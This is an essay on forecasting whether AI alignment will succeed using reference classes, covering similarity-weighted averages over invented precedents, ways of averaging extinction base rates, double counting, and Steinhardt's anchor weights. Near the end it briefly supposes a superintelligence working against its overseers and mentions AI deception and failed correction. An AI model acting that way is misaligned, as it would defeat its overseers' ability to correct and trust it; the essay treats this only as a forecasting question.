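Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tested a simplified form of structured analogies on a large technical project. They gave business students, whom they called "semi-experts", a disguised description of a real European mission to another planet. There were 55 students according to the abstract and 53 according to the text. The students had to predict whether the mission would take close-up pictures, whether it would find water, and what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. Everyone answered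 the first two questions correctly, so only the third, which offered five possible answers, could show a difference between the methods. Students working unaided were right 22.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing, compared with 27.3% for those who first listed and rated analogies and 57.1% for groups that discussed their analogies.

These results are weaker than they look. The first figure is 12 students out of 53, and the second fits 12 out of 44, so the number of right answers apparently didn't rise. The percentage rose because some students missed the second session. The third figure fits four groups out of seven, although the paper mentions eight. The groups also had two hours and an internet connection, while the unaided students had five minutes. Most group members had already answered the same question at least once. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration made no difference,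 with 44% accuracy for experts working alone and 42% for those who consulted others.

### How far these tasks are from alignment

In all these tests, forecasters predicted an outcome from others of the same kind, such as a takeover from other takeovers or a film's revenue from other films' revenues. The space mission was the most ambitious case, but other probes had visited other planets. Most of these comparison groups would count as proper reference classes under Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule about similarity.

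Because the revenues of past films are known, the researchers could also use a regression to check how much weight the similarity ratings deserve. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2023), in *Reference class selection in similarity‐based forecasting of corporate sales growth*, go further by choosing a separate peer group for each company. They prefer the groups whose predicted range of sales best matches the sales that companies went on to make. The weights on boilers and aviation remain opinions because there is no record of superintelligences to check them against.

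Lovallo says he has never met a problem he couldn't find a reference class for, and that people who think their project is brand new only need to "abstract a little bit". One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI was the first to sell. Newcomers had entered the medical device market before, and they had usually done badly. EMI lost money on the scanner, even though its inventor won a Nobel Prize. This reference class was useful because the question was how a company would do in a new market. It would not have helped predict whether the scanner would produce a usable image.

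Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts were all about what people would decide, as are many questions about AI alignment. An administrator could ask experts whether a company with a competitor close behind will delay a release to fix a known fault. The *Sultana* and OceanGate's *Titan* would be reasonable precedents, along with voyages that someone postponed. Green and Armstrong's results suggest recruiting people who have lived through such decisions, such as accident investigators and security engineers, though they would need to understand AI companies well enough to rate how similar the precedents are. The tests offer much less support for using the method to predict whether a superintelligence will do what its developers intend.

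### Four precedents and two questions

The simplest way to combine precedents by similarity is a weighted average:

estimate = sum of (similarity × outcome) ÷ sum of similarities

An outcome is 1 if the precedent turned out a certain way and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that an optimist and a pessimist rate four of the engineering precedents from 0 to 10. The weights are invented:

| Precedent | Optimist's weight | Pessimist's weight | Eventually made safe? | Safe before the first fatal failure? |
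|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Aviation | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Apollo | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Computer security | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The optimist gives most weight to aviation, because engineers learned from each crash, and the pessimist to computer security, because it involves an adversary. If the question is whether the technology was eventually made safe, the estimates are:

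- Optimist: (6 + 8 + 6 + 0) ÷ 22 = 0.91
- Pessimist: (3 + 3 + 4 + 0) ÷ 18 = 0.56

Although the two disagree strongly about the weights, both estimates are above one half. But if only one attempt is possible, the relevant question is whether people made the technology safe before it first killed anyone. Boilers burst, aircraft crashed, and a fire on the ground killed three Apollo astronauts before the program's first crewed flight. The first three outcomes therefore change from 1 to 0, and every set of weights gives an estimate of 0. If the question is instead whether humanity survived the failures, all the outcomes are 1 and every set of weights gives an estimate of 1.

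The choice of which outcome to measure matters more than the weights, which affect the result only when the precedents differ on that outcome. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree about whether aviation deserves a weight of 8 or 3 would do better to discuss whether people could recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure, since that determines which outcome to measure.

A judgement about a single case can also change the estimates. Apollo landed safely six times and then ended, so one could argue that nobody ever made travel to the Moon safe. If Apollo is scored as 0 under "eventually made safe", the optimist's estimate falls to 0.64 and the pessimist's to 0.33. Even after no successes in four cases, Laplace's rule gives the next case a 1 in 6 chance of success, so an estimate of 0 doesn't mean that success is impossible.

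The formula also doesn't reflect how poor the precedents are. If the optimist decided that all four were barely relevant and cut the weights to 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the estimate would still be 0.91, because only the proportions matter. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (Radoc, Sugden and Turocy, 2018) describes a theory of choice by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler that avoids this problem. In their theory, people multiply the value of each past result by that case's similarity to the present problem and add up the products, but don't divide by the total similarity, so a few weakly similar cases produce only a small total.

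A forecaster who wants a probability can get a similar effect by adding an imaginary precedent to represent ignorance. Its outcome is 0.5, and the forecaster has to choose its weight. If that weight is 10, the optimist's original weights give a probability of 0.78, and the reduced weights give 0.57, close to an even chance.

Green and Armstrong's data cast some doubt on weighting by similarity at all. Their rule of following the closest precedent was right 46% of the time, while four rules that pooled all the precedents, including one that picked the outcome with the highest total similarity, were right only 39% or 40% of the time. Yet following the closest precedent would be reckless for AI alignment, because the optimist would follow aviation and predict certain success, while the pessimist would follow computer security and predict certain failure. The film and investment studies supported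 using many cases, possibly because errors in several estimates of a quantity, such as revenue, partly cancel out, whereas the possible outcomes of a strike can't be averaged.

### Two ways to average

Some reference classes supply a probability instead of a yes or a no, and then the result depends on the kind of average. In Freitas-Groff's count of base rates, the class of new dominant species gave a 6.69% chance of extinction within fifty years, and the class of known extinction threats gave 0.00539%. The arithmetic mean, half the sum, is 3.3%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds:

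- Convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*): 0.0717 and 0.0000539
- Multiply them and take the square root: 0.00197
- Convert back to a probability: 0.2%

The arithmetic mean is 17 times as high as the geometric mean, although both give the two classes equal weight, because Freitas-Groff's two figures differ by a factor of more than 1,200. The choice matters much less when the figures are closer together. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses two experts who put the chance of something at 1% and 10%, which gives an arithmetic mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of the odds of 3.2%.

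The arithmetic mean largely ignores how small the smaller figure is. If the estimate from known threats had been one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean would still be 3.3%, but the geometric mean would fall below one in three million. A geometric mean also becomes zero if any estimate is zero. Freitas-Groff avoided this by replacing each zero with the smallest nonzero figure, so the result depends partly on an estimate of something else.

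The right average depends on why the figures differ. If exactly one class is the right guide, and each is equally likely to be the right one, the chance of extinction is the arithmetic mean, half of 6.69% plus half of 0.00539%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

The two classes look more like rival accounts of what a superintelligence would be, either a new dominant species or one more alleged threat that never materialises. That favours the arithmetic mean but does not justify the equal weights. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the species class is the right guide would get 0.7%. Because the threat class adds almost nothing, the estimate is roughly 6.69% multiplied by one's confidence in the species class.

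### The same history counted twice

Freitas-Groff's species class measures the loss of large animals in three ways: by species, by genera, and by large and medium-sized mammal species, 34% of which died out. These measures cover largely the same extinctions, so a forecaster who gave each one full weight would count the spread of humans three times. Freitas-Groff did not give each one full weight.

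An advocate can do this on purpose. Suppose the optimist persuades the pessimist to replace aviation with airliners, helicopters and air traffic control, each with an outcome of 1 and a weight of 3. The pessimist's estimate rises from 0.56 to 16 ÷ 24, or 0.67, without any new evidence. The pessimist could respond in kind by dividing computer security into viruses, stolen passwords and ransomware, each with a weight of 8, which would lower the original 0.56 to 10 ÷ 34, or 0.29. Dividing the original weight among the parts prevents this, so the three kinds of aviation would get 1 each.

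Precedents can also overlap without sharing any events. Boilers and aviation have separate histories, but both became safe because people survived the accidents and investigated them. If that can't happen with a superintelligence, both precedents fail together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 for unrelated cases and 1 for cases that always agree. If every pair among *n* precedents has the same correlation, together they are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

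effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between precedents is 0.5, four are worth 1.6 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than 2. A long list of technologies that became safe through trial and error is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases. One technology that became safe in some other way could add more evidence than ten more that became safe through trial and error.

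It is less clear how often people make this mistake. Radoc and colleagues review experiments in which people choosing investments ignored the tendency of some to rise and fall together, even when they knew about it. In one of these experiments, people did better when the stakes were much higher. In their own experiment, Radoc and colleagues had people value lotteries and did not find the kind of correlation neglect that reasoning from similar cases would produce. None of this research concerned historical precedents.

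### Steinhardt's anchors

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has published a set of weights for the "anchors" he uses to think about future AI, not all of which are past cases. In his series *More Is Different for AI*, he writes that most discussions of how AI might fail start from existing systems or from humans. In January 2022, he added thought experiments, such as asking what an ideal optimiser would do (Steinhardt 2022, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*). He thinks three anchors are much better than two, since each has its own weaknesses.

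In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Evolution got 0.5, the economy 0.4, humans 0.3, corporations and biological systems 0.2 each, and non-human animals 0.1. He gave broad classes much more weight than single examples. He thought many people implicitly weight current systems five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse, and that neither ratio is defensible. Thought experiments can sometimes reveal important future developments that often can't be seen in current systems.

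In the comments on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, readers disputed the low weight given to humans. One argued that a thinking machine belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else. Steinhardt answered that humans provide only one data point, while complex systems provide many. Their disagreement reflects a familiar choice between a narrow class with little data and a broad one that leaves out relevant features.

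Another commenter said it was hard to assign weights at all without a more specific question, because future AI will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Comparing Steinhardt's weights with Quintin Pope's supports this. Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking, while Steinhardt's figures give humans about 3%. They nearly agree on evolution, at 4% and 5%. But Pope was asking how an AI's goals arise from its training, and Steinhardt was asking about future AI in general, so they may not disagree about humans. Steinhardt accepted that the weights should vary with the question, but defended the list as a quick way to expose strong, unstated disagreements.

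Steinhardt's weights also can't be used directly in the formula, because a thought experiment has no outcome to multiply. He uses anchors to generate hypotheses. If a hypothesis comes from one of his three main anchors and he can't firmly rule it out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. This may be the better use of precedents for alignment, since researchers can check hypotheses about deception or failed correction against current models.

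### Limiting the room for manoeuvre

Forecasters who want a number can guard against choosing the one they like, most usefully by settling the list of precedents, and the exact question about their outcomes, before anyone looks at the results. Lovallo advises a company's whole team to agree on the cases first, including the most senior person, who might otherwise dislike the answer and send everyone back to find different cases. This is harder for alignment, because everyone already knows what happened to boilers and Apollo. A forecaster can get around that by writing down a rule for inclusion, such as every technology that killed at least a thousand people in its first fifty years, and asking someone else to find the cases. This need not take long, as Lovallo recalls that during the Iraq war an American colonel, Kalev Sepp, compiled 53 past counterinsurgencies in two or three days.

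The list should include the other side's precedents. When Lovallo and his sister were settling their parents' estate, he was in effect the seller and she the buyer. They agreed to choose a set of reference cases together and let those cases determine the payment. Optimists and pessimists about alignment could likewise each nominate five precedents and then rate all ten. They would find that some don't fit the question. For example, nobody could say whether alchemy was "eventually made safe", so they could include it only by asking something else, such as whether the effort achieved its aim.

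Once there is an estimate, leaving out one precedent at a time shows which of them it depends on. For the question of whether the technology was eventually made safe, the four invented cases give:

| Left out | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Steam boilers | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Aviation | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Apollo | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Computer security | 1.00 | 1.00 |

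The pessimist's case depends on computer security, the only failure on the list. Without it, the pessimist would be certain of success. Computer security is relevant mainly if a superintelligence would work against its overseers. The two sides would learn more from experiments on whether training produces such behaviour than from further debate about boilers.

The forecaster should then report the whole range instead of the figure in the middle. Here the range is 0.43 to 1.00 if the question is whether a technology eventually became safe, but the figure is 0 if the question is whether it became safe before killing anyone. A government that saw only the pessimist's 0.56 might think the odds were slightly in its favour, without realising that the figure assumes people can try again after a fatal failure.
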